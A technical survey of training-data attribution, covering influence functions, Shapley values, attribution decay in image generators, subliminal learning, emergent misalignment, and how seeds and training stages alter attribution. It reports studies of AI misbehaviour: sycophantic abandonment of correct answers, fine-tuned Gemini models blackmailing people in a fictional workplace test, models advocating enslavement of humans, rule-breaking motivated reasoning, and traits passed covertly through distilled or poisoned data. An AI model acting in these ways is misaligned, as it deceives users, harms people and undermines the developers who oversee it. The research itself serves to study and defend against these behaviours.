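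The interaction, $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$, does separate the cases, since it is −1 when either document suffices and +1 when both are needed. It requires all four models in the table, and each further document doubles the number of models. Exact Shapley values would take 512 training runs for nine sources and more than a quadrillion for fifty documents, so researchers estimate them from a sample of orders or calculate them for a few large sources.

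### Attribution decay in image generators

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested how much any single unit of training data matters to an image generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. For each image, they removed one unit, generated the image again from the same noise, and measured how much it changed. The image's counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single removal produced. If the radius is small, the model would have made nearly the same image without any one of the units.

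Finding the radius by retraining would mean training 744 more models for a generator trained on the work of 744 artists. Dai and Gifford avoided this by building each generator as an ensemble of separately trained diffusion models and averaging their predictions at every step. Each unit of data gets a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit for each member of the ensemble, and a member trains on the unit only if its digit is 1. To remove the unit, they switch off every member that trained on it.

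Four members and two 1s in each codeword give six possible codewords. Removing unit 1100 switches off the first two members. Every other codeword has a 1 in the third or fourth place, so at least one remaining member trained on each of the other units. The same holds for ensembles of any size if the codewords all differ and contain the same number of 1s. Twelve members allow 924 codewords, which would be enough for the 744 artists.

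Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. A unit was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law. The power law fit differences between pixels ($R^2 = 0.85$) better than differences in what the images showed ($R^2 = 0.59$). Dai and Gifford call this shrinkage attribution decay.

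The radius might fall because a single image makes up less of a larger dataset. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 units, so that each removal always took out about 1% of the data. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. Another concern is that switching off members makes the ensemble smaller, which retraining would not do, as Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) note in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary models, enough to leave out each image in turn from training sets of 256 and 1,024. The radius fell there too, but this check covers only a small part of the ensembles' range.

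Attribution by resemblance became less reliable as datasets grew. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image that most closely matched a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the generated image largely unchanged.

The paper concludes that attribution is "practically impossible" for current image generators, some of which train on about a billion images. That is a large extrapolation from 162,770 images, and the removals did have some effect, even if it was small. When the researchers restricted images to pure black and white pixels so that exact matches were possible, only 14 of 3,731 images stayed identical after every removal. The paper also acknowledges that commercial models reproduce a training image almost exactly about once in a million attempts, and attribution may still work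 for those images.

### Whether removable data can be responsible

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece "didn't affect the output". He adds that if the same is true of every other piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

Removing one document at a time can miss the causes of a behaviour. If documents A and B are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing either one alone changes nothing, which would suggest that neither had an effect. Yet a model trained without both would not show the behaviour. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a standard objection to defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

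Murata and colleagues produced a real example with an image generator built from a shared base model and a small add-on for each data source, trained only on that source. Leaving out an add-on gives exactly the model that the same procedure would have built without that source. They added near-duplicates of two of the nine original sources, each of which taught the model to draw an invented character. With every source present, an automatic judge recognised the requested character in 75% of the images. Removing either source in a pair left the rate at 73% or 76%, and removing both reduced it to zero.

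Murata and colleagues also calculated how well each reduced model could reconstruct the original images, and this finer measure did detect an effect. Removing one twin raised the reconstruction error by 0.0046 or 0.0047, and removing both raised it by 0.013. A continuous measure can therefore reveal partial redundancy that a yes-or-no measure misses, although the two single effects still add up to less than the joint effect.

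The linear datamodeling score would not have revealed the problem. Scores based on removing one source at a time achieved a linear datamodeling score of 0.81 on this set of sources, close to the 0.84 agreement between two halves of the same measurements. They predicted the order of the results well across random subsets, but did not show that removing both twins would eliminate the character.

Dai and Gifford's experiments support the claim that a generated image often does not depend on any single image, person or artist, which is narrower than the claim in the interview. They suggest that this happens because important features recur throughout the training data. If so, the removed data contained those features, and the model could do without it only because other data contained them too. The paper is more careful than the interview and states that its main findings do not rule out attribution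 to groups.

The choice of measure would matter in a scheme that pays artists for their influence on an image generator. If a hundred artists work in the same style, removing any one artist's work from the training data may change nothing, so a scheme that paid for the effect of each removal would pay them nothing. Yet the generator might be unable to produce the style if the work of all hundred were removed. Shapley values would give each artist a small share, which seems fairer, but they would not show whether the generator needed all hundred artists or only one.

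### Sycophancy spread across preference data

According to MIT, whether attribution decay occurs in large language models is still an open question. One behaviour of Olmo 3, however, has a cause that is similarly spread over many examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 wordings of the objection. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference training.

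Nearly all the preference data falls into two groups of 125,000 pairs each. In one, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Neither group contains visible examples of the behaviour.

Goodfire's probe had found 30,000 pairs behind much of OLMo 2's harmful compliance. When Blank and colleagues tried it on sycophancy, removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, nearly a quarter of the data, did not reduce the behaviour.

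The search may have failed because the probe ranked the pairs badly, but two further results make a small, concentrated cause less likely. First, the team used a different method to choose the 25,000 Qwen pairs that should teach the most sycophancy. Models trained on these pairs were less than three percentage points more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random pairs, although the same method had worked on another dataset. Second, when the team trained on random samples of the Qwen pairs, sycophancy grew steadily with sample size, much as the model's general ability to tell chosen from rejected responses did. Each pair seems to contribute a little to the sycophancy.

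About 75,000 random Qwen pairs were enough to reach the full 32%. A developer could therefore discard more than 70% of the preference data, including everything GPT-4.1 had judged, without making the model less sycophantic. Yet training on the GPT-judged pairs alone also raised the sycophancy rate, by a little less than half as much as the full dataset did. Dai's reasoning would still imply that none of the discarded data affected the model's sycophancy.

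Blank and colleagues' experiments still point to a cause, the contrast between two particular models' responses, which can have an effect without any individual pair standing out. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping their chosen and rejected labels gave 0.6%. The team then generated new responses to the same prompts with 15 other pairings of models. The trained model's sycophancy increased with how much more sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen responses was than the one that wrote the rejected responses ($R^2 = 0.76$). Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase, whereas six other training objectives that contrast two kinds of response produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

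However, preference training may not be the usual source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports, much as Huang and Cai did, that preference training often adds little or no sycophancy to what earlier stages produced. Blank and colleagues themselves found that sycophancy fell slightly at that stage in the official version of Tülu 3 8B, but more than doubled when they repeated the preference training with responses from the two Qwen models. The findings probably differ partly because the responses came from different sources and partly because the studies measure sycophancy differently.

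Human preferences also explain less than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Scoring a group

Investigators usually score a group by adding up its members' influence scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples separately and taking the top ones ignores every interaction between them. The sum overstates the value of adding two near-duplicates to a training set, because the second adds little once the first is there. It understates the effect of removing a set of similar examples, because each score measures the effect of removing one example while the others remain. Redundancy is also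 a likely reason why recall fell in Yu and colleagues' benchmark as more documents taught the same fact.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i, \theta^\star)$, so that the ordinary formula predicts a movement of $u_i/N$ in the parameters when training leaves out example $i$. For a group $S$, their estimate is

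$$f(\theta_{-S}) - f(\theta^\star) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla f^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j$$

The first term is the usual sum. In the second term, $H_f$ is the Hessian of the behaviour $f$, not of the training loss. If $f$ is a loss that curves upwards, the term for a pair of examples is positive when removing each one moves the parameters in a similar direction, and negative when the two movements oppose each other.

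The one-parameter model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how much this helps. Removing the 3 and the 10 raises its loss on the query from 0.5 to 6.125, while the ordinary sum predicts only 1.75. The values of $u$ for 3 and 10 are 1 and −6, which add up to −5. The second term is therefore $25/32$, or 0.78, which raises the prediction to 2.53. Across all six subsets of two numbers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses rises from 0.77 to 0.90, and no predicted loss is negative any longer.

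The remaining error occurs because the formula still underestimates how far $t$ moves. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues proposed a correction for this in 2020, but it is unstable for neural networks. When Heo and colleagues added it to their own method, the results either hardly changed or became much worse.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining six small models, using groups of similar examples because those are the hardest for ordinary influence functions. Their method had the highest rank correlation in all six tests, exceeding that of the ordinary sum by up to 0.67. Their derivation also predicts that, in a classifier, similar images with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar images with different labels have a greater effect together because the pair helps the model learn the boundary between the classes.

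Another experiment used the method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B, selecting 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. The average test score was 57.3 with ordinary influence scores, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the correction. The poor result for ordinary scores suggests that the highest-scoring examples were often near-copies of one another. The experiment shows that the correction helps in choosing data to add, but it does not test whether the method predicts the effect of deleting a group from a language model's training data.

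The correction cannot handle complete redundancy. If small changes to the finished model make no difference to a behaviour, the behaviour's slope and curvature are both zero, and the formula predicts that removing any group would have no effect. An investigator who suspects that two groups are substitutes has to remove both and retrain.

### Attributing to sources, topics, stages and mixtures

Attributing a behaviour to a whole source or topic can work where attributing it to single examples fails, because removing the whole group can also remove examples that would substitute for the suspected one. Matlin and colleagues saw a pattern in Olmo 3's social reasoning only after averaging their scores over categories of text. Tice and colleagues found a large effect when they replaced nearly all discussion of AI in the pretraining data, although no single article about AI is likely to have mattered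 much. Researchers can also test an entire training stage, which is a still larger unit, by branching from the checkpoint before it.

The amount removed matters as much as the choice of group. Suppose any one of 20 documents is enough to teach a behaviour. If a developer deletes each with a probability of 90%, at least one survives 88% of the time, and the model still learns the behaviour. If the model instead needs all 20, deleting each with a probability of 10% leaves all of them in place just 12% of the time. Developers can distinguish these cases by retraining with different fractions of the group removed. A single test that removes a tenth of the group could make it look irrelevant when any one of its documents is enough to teach the behaviour.

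A group's effect also depends on the rest of the training data. In Murata and colleagues' generator, two invented artists covered each subject, and when the researchers removed one artist, the other's style usually took its place. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Researchers who attribute a behaviour to a source should therefore specify the data mixture in which they tested it.

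Attributing a behaviour to larger and larger groups of training examples eventually becomes useless because, as Dai and Gifford observe, anyone can correctly attribute every image to the entire training set. The most useful group is the smallest one whose removal still changes the behaviour. Their results suggest that for image generators trained on large datasets, this group is often larger than one artist's complete work.

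## Traits passed on by data that does not display them

An investigator who has found the documents that caused a behaviour may still be unable to tell from reading them what the model learned. Training on lists of numbers can give a model a favourite animal, and training on flawed computer code can make it give malicious advice about everyday life. Keyword searches and language model judges score examples by their visible content, so they can miss such causes.

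### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from training data that does not display it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. The effect occurs in distillation, where one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). In the design summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher receives a prompt describing it as obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The student trains only on the lists, which never mention cats. When later asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), gives the example of a preference for owls and warns that unwanted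 traits can persist in the same way after developers have scrubbed the data.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the scrubbing had left related references in the data. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait. That makes an obvious reference unlikely, but a pattern can affect training even if no model can identify it.

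Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may matter less when developers train all of a model's parameters. The paper concerns open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

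### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that some transfer is to be expected when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simple version takes only a few lines. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$, and training on a trait moves the teacher a small distance $\delta$. Let $g(\theta)$ be a model's outputs on the number prompts, and let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes with each parameter at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student learns to imitate them by reducing the squared difference, its first step is

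$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's own move was a gradient step that lowered a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, with $\delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}$, the student's step changes that loss by about

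$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}\cdot\Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its fondness for owls is $a$, its output on number prompts is $a + 2b$, and both parameters start at zero. Training on owls moves the teacher to $a = 0.1$, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student that takes one step towards that output, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves to $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.02$, so training on numbers has made it slightly fonder of owls. A student from a different base model might have a number output of $-a + 2b$. The same step would move it to $a = -0.01$, making it slightly less fond of owls.

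This argument covers one small training step and establishes only the direction of the change, so the transfer could be too weak to notice, and later steps could undo it. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters. A teacher that is only prompted about cats keeps its original parameters, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

Experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits support the idea that the student has to resemble the teacher internally. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* varied how closely the student's and teacher's starting parameters matched. The student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the similarity of their internal representations. Freezing the student's input layer, so that its representations could not move towards the teacher's, prevented the transfer.

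### Random numbers without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (November 2026) removed the teacher, and with it the worry about leftover references. They trained models on 19,990 prompts that ask for more numbers, with replies from an ordinary random number generator. They first trained a model on all of this data, then used gradients to estimate how much each number in the replies pushed that model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same data but left some of the numbers out of the loss.

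Llama-3.2-1B named the elephant in 17% of its answers before this training. When the training ignored the 27% of numbers ranked least favourable to elephants, the rate rose to 80%. Ignoring the 27% ranked most favourable lowered it to about zero, while ignoring random numbers left it near the original rate. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% but barely changed the rate for polar bears. The effect came from numbers throughout the ranking, not just a few. When Long and Paulo divided the ranking into tenths and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from one end to the other.

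No number in this data refers to an elephant, so neither a person nor a judge model could have found the influential ones by reading. Gradient scores identified them, and retraining confirmed the result. This is one of the clearest successes for gradient methods on language models. However, Long and Paulo knew which behaviour to look for and controlled the whole training run, advantages that many investigators lack. The scores also had to come from a suitable model. Selecting numbers with scores from the original Llama, before it had trained on any random numbers, raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%.

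### Traits that survive filtering

Developers fine-tune models on responses from stronger models more often than on random numbers. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, examines three unwanted traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after supervised fine-tuning. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents with that date. It blackmailed people in a version of Anthropic's fictional workplace test. Deleting the training examples that showed these traits often did little to reduce them.

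To find out why, the researchers compared Gemini's fine-tuning with that of Olmo 3, a model that did not show the traits. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model doubted the date and blackmailed people. With Olmo 3's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written, it largely did neither. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave similar results to the original answers. Since the prompts never changed, the difference had to come from the answers.

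The next experiments mixed the two sets of answers. For date confusion, the important prompts were the 734 where either answer mentioned a date.

| Answers on the 734 date prompts | Answers on the other prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Olmo 3's originals | Yes |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Olmo 3's originals | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
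| Olmo 3's originals | Olmo 3's originals | No |

Deleting the date prompts (third row) is the filter most developers would try first, but it fails because Gemini's answers on other subjects are enough to pass on the trait. Replacing the date answers (fourth row) succeeds because it gives the student good examples of how to handle dates. The date answers and the remaining answers can each produce the trait alone, like the two documents that each teach the same fact. An investigator who tried only deletion would therefore wrongly conclude that the date prompts were irrelevant, and one who tried only replacement would wrongly conclude that they were the whole cause.

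Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails people because it readily plays a part, and that the student inherits this readiness. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that Claude treated the scenario as a story to continue. But role-play cannot be the only way the behaviour is passed on, because almost every set of Gemini answers tested affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, raised it.

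Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for these results, because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different parameters. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often. Distress, by contrast, depended little on the teacher and fell when the prompts changed. Google DeepMind leaves open whether the other two traits spread because the filters missed mild instances or because the student learned from the answers as a whole what kind of assistant it should be.

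A filter can also fail because it screens for the wrong thing. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up reasons for breaking a rule against them. Students from three model families picked up the habit from its responses, and this could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas where either choice was allowed. A filter for broken rules would have found none in that data, although a careful reader might have noticed reasoning that favoured the gamble.

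### Searching for a trait nobody has named

In these studies, the researchers knew which trait to test for. In *GhostBusters*, a post from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda try to find the trait from the data alone, using a method called GradDiff. They apply it to Phantom Transfer, a collection of datasets in which the teacher had a hidden preference, with clean datasets for comparison.

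Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) reports the results, but it is a satirical summary written by a language model, so the details deserve some caution. The teacher and student were both Gemma 3 12B, and the teacher had a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher answered 4,000 ordinary requests, and each answer was paired with a clean one. For the four datasets, GradDiff produced the labels US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. A competing method, ActDiff, produced labels less clearly related to the preferences.

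These labels would give an investigator a good idea of where to look, but they identify only a topic, not the student's attitude to it. Someone who saw the label "Soviet history" would still have to question the student to learn whether it admires or despises Stalin. The labels also suggest that the data still contained traces of the traits. If the answers about the United Kingdom used more British spelling than their counterparts, the filter had removed the overt references but left a visible clue. Some of the transfer may therefore be ordinary generalisation from weak hints.

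Once the researchers knew the hidden preference, they could remove much of it by replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones. Barlark reports that choosing which answers to replace with a new method, SwapMagic, cut the rate at which the student mentioned the preferred subject from 63% to 31%. Choosing them with MAGIC, the exact unrolling method, cut it to 37%. Both methods trace the answers' effects through training. A language model judge, which only read the answers, cut the rate to 54%, and random choice cut it to 61%.

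Finding a hidden trait in a real dataset would be harder. The researchers describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test, and their methods were slow and expensive to run. A developer whose model picks up a strange behaviour from another company's model will rarely have a clean version of every answer for comparison, and the data may carry several traits at once.

### Emergent misalignment

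Unlike the harmless-looking data in subliminal learning, the training data in emergent misalignment may look bad, but the resulting behaviour goes far beyond it. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model went on to advocate enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Bad advice had the same effect in the experiments described earlier, and even purely aesthetic preferences can produce it.

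In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Anyone who scored only the code would have rated the original and modified datasets as equally dangerous. The apparent purpose made the difference, since an assistant that secretly inserts flaws into a user's program is behaving badly, while one that supplies a requested teaching example is not. Because the cause lies in the request and the response together, a search for insecure code would find only part of it.

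### Tracing misalignment to villains on the web

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model acquires the potential for a bad character in pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning brings that character out. Vetter and colleagues tried to find where the character comes from. After they fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, 17% to 35% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Models trained on good advice in the same fields almost never gave such answers.

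The researchers then broke the models' activations into many thousands of features and compared the two versions of each model. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation had become more active, while those for refusal and for being an assistant had become less active. They picked 25 to 39 candidates per model and tested each by steering, as researchers do with persona vectors. About a fifth of the candidates made a well-behaved model misaligned. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool had almost no such effect, so the results are strong evidence that some of the features can cause misalignment.

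Next, the team ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. The top pages for the sarcasm features shared a tone more than a subject.

The ranking does not show that the models learned to be villains from such pages. A page activates a feature because it resembles whatever the feature responds to, and the model may have learned the feature from quite different text. The developers have not published the models' training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched an open collection from the Olmo project as a stand-in, and the pages they found may not have been in that data. They acknowledge both limits. The direct test would be to add or remove such pages during pretraining, which they lacked the resources to do.

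They did run a smaller causal test, but its result did not match what the ranking suggests. They turned the pages for three features into question-and-answer pairs, keeping as much of the human wording as possible, and fine-tuned models on them. The rate of misaligned answers never exceeded 5%, and in the case with the highest rate, about a third of all answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same pages, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and remained mostly coherent. With new pairs inspired by random pages, the rate was 4.0%.

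The content of the pages seems to matter only when it is presented in a form that works as an example of how an assistant behaves. The comparison with random pages probably overstates how much the feature ranking contributed, because the team also used language models to select the most misaligned pairs. Fine-tuning a finished model on a page is also a poor substitute for including that page in pretraining, so the human-written pages may still have helped shape the features, even though fine-tuning on them did not produce the behaviour.

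### The effect depends on the model

The villain pages show that a ranking of training data by its resemblance to a behaviour can look convincing before anyone has tested it. But such a ranking may leave out the data that caused the behaviour, as the random numbers show. Retraining can test the ranking, but only if it uses the right model.

In the two-parameter example, the same numbers made one student fonder of owls and another less fond. In real experiments, too, a training example has no fixed effect of its own. Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ between models, and that the method works best on models that read a three-digit number as a single token. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer them afterwards.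 An example's effect also depends on the rest of the training set. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data.

Developers therefore cannot certify a dataset as safe by reading it, or by training one small model on it and finding nothing wrong. They can, however, keep a record of which model wrote each response. Google DeepMind's researchers were able to trace two traits to the teacher only because they knew which model wrote each response. They did not know which feature of the teacher's responses carried the traits.

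## How random seeds, data order and later training change the answer

A training example's effect also varies between training runs of the same model. Two runs with the same documents and settings but different random seeds can produce models that behave differently, because the seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. An explanation of a behaviour in one run may therefore not hold for another.

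A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this happens. One document trains it towards $a + b = 2$ and another, the anchor, trains it towards $a = 1$, both with squared-error losses. With both documents, every run ends at $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. Without the anchor, any pair that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. Training then always changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the result depends on where the run starts. A run that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends with $a = 1$, one that starts at $(1, 0)$ ends with $a = 1.5$, and one that starts at $(0, 1)$ ends with $a = 0.5$.

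If the behaviour is the value of $a$, removing the anchor and retraining from scratch can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. Removing the anchor and continuing from the finished model changes nothing, because that model already fits the other document. The influence function also gives an effect of zero, because the anchor's gradient is zero at the finished model.

A neural network has far more freedom of this kind, because its loss is non-convex, with many separate low points and flat valleys.

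### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula on networks that classify iris flowers and are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They compared the estimates with the actual effect of removing an example and continuing training from the finished model. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower for deeper networks.

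Weight decay helps because it makes some solutions better than others. In the two-parameter model, it would favour equal values of $a$ and $b$, so every run would end near $a = 1$ even without the anchor.

Two years later, Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates were accurate but measured something other than removal. Let $\theta^s$ be the finished model's parameters, whether or not training had reached a minimum, and let $D_i(\theta, \theta^s)$ measure how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's output. For an example $z$, influence functions approximate the move from $\theta^s$ to

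$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were, the middle term makes the model worse at $z$, and the last term keeps the model's parameters close to what they were. Grosse and colleagues later checked EK-FAC against this adjusted question.

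Bae and colleagues tested this on five networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured effects.

| Network | Retraining from scratch without the example | Continuing from the finished model without it | Minimising the expression above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
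| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 deletions, so the first two columns are imprecise, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Most of the mismatch with removal came from starting at the finished model, keeping the parameters near it, and treating unfinished training as finished. The straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse of the Hessian mattered much less. In a small language model, unfinished training contributed most. When such a model trains for longer without an example, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than the missing example.

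This is a good defence of the calculation, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know what deleting data and retraining would do, because the estimates for these networks had almost no relation to the actual effect.

Both papers studied small networks. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied models with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether each method's top-ranked example for a harmful response was itself harmful. When half the data was harmful, three gradient methods were right at least 92% of the time. When 8% was harmful, they were right at most 7% of the time, no better than picking at random. A method that compares activations was right 98% of the time.

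The test assumes that the harmful examples were the influential ones. That is reasonable here, because fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the model's safety training almost intact, but the test doesn't measure how well the scores predict the effect of deleting single examples. One of the paper's explanations, that parameter changes do not track changes in behaviour, is also doubtful. The researchers infer this because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, but the influence formula also uses the direction of the movement, so two equally long moves can have very different predicted effects.

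More recent gradient scores have passed some retraining tests, including Long and Paulo's experiment with random numbers.

### Influence that changes during training

A training example can improve a model's predictions at one point in training and worsen them at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues showed this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), using a small network that learns the features of various animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. During the first stage, training on the dog improves its predictions about the sparrow, because both are animals. During the second, training on the dog makes those predictions worse, because the network is now learning to tell the two apart.

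Retraining without the dog showed the same reversal. The researchers also left examples out for short periods only, which had the largest effect when it coincided with the peak in estimated influence.

They found similar changes in Pythia language models. To estimate influence at a checkpoint, they sampled many parameter settings near it and measured whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. Opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but this became negative as the model learned to tell them apart. Tokens in repeated patterns began to influence one another strongly around step 128, and this influence peaked around step 30,000 before declining. In a further experiment, they gave repeated patterns extra weight. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when done just as the heads began to form than when done earlier.

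Methods such as TracIn add up a training example's effects over the whole run, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose training on a dog example lowers the loss on a sparrow example by 3 in one stage and raises it by 3 in the next. The total is zero, which may correctly predict that deleting the dog example would leave the finished model unchanged, but the example still affected what the model learned in both stages. An investigator who wants to know why an ability appeared when it did needs separate scores for each stage.

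### Following a long training run

Unrolling methods such as SOURCE and MAGIC take timing into account, and two 2026 studies measured how far they can be trusted. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defined an example's true effect narrowly, as the difference in final loss when the example is left out of one training step and every other batch stays the same.

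The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Many of these formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose an example has a gradient of 0.1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another. Under plain gradient descent, it moves the first parameter ten times as far as the second. If recent gradients were typically 10 for the first and 0.01 for the second, AdamW scales the example's gradients to 0.01 and 1, so the example moves the second parameter a hundred times as far as the first.

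Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows AdamW's actual steps. The table gives the rank correlation with the true effects for two language models.

| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

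Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of removing an example is linear. Each step adds to this error, so it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. Scores are therefore more reliable for examples near the end of a run than for early ones. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. In small image classifiers, these estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an investigator could use them to decide which scores to distrust.

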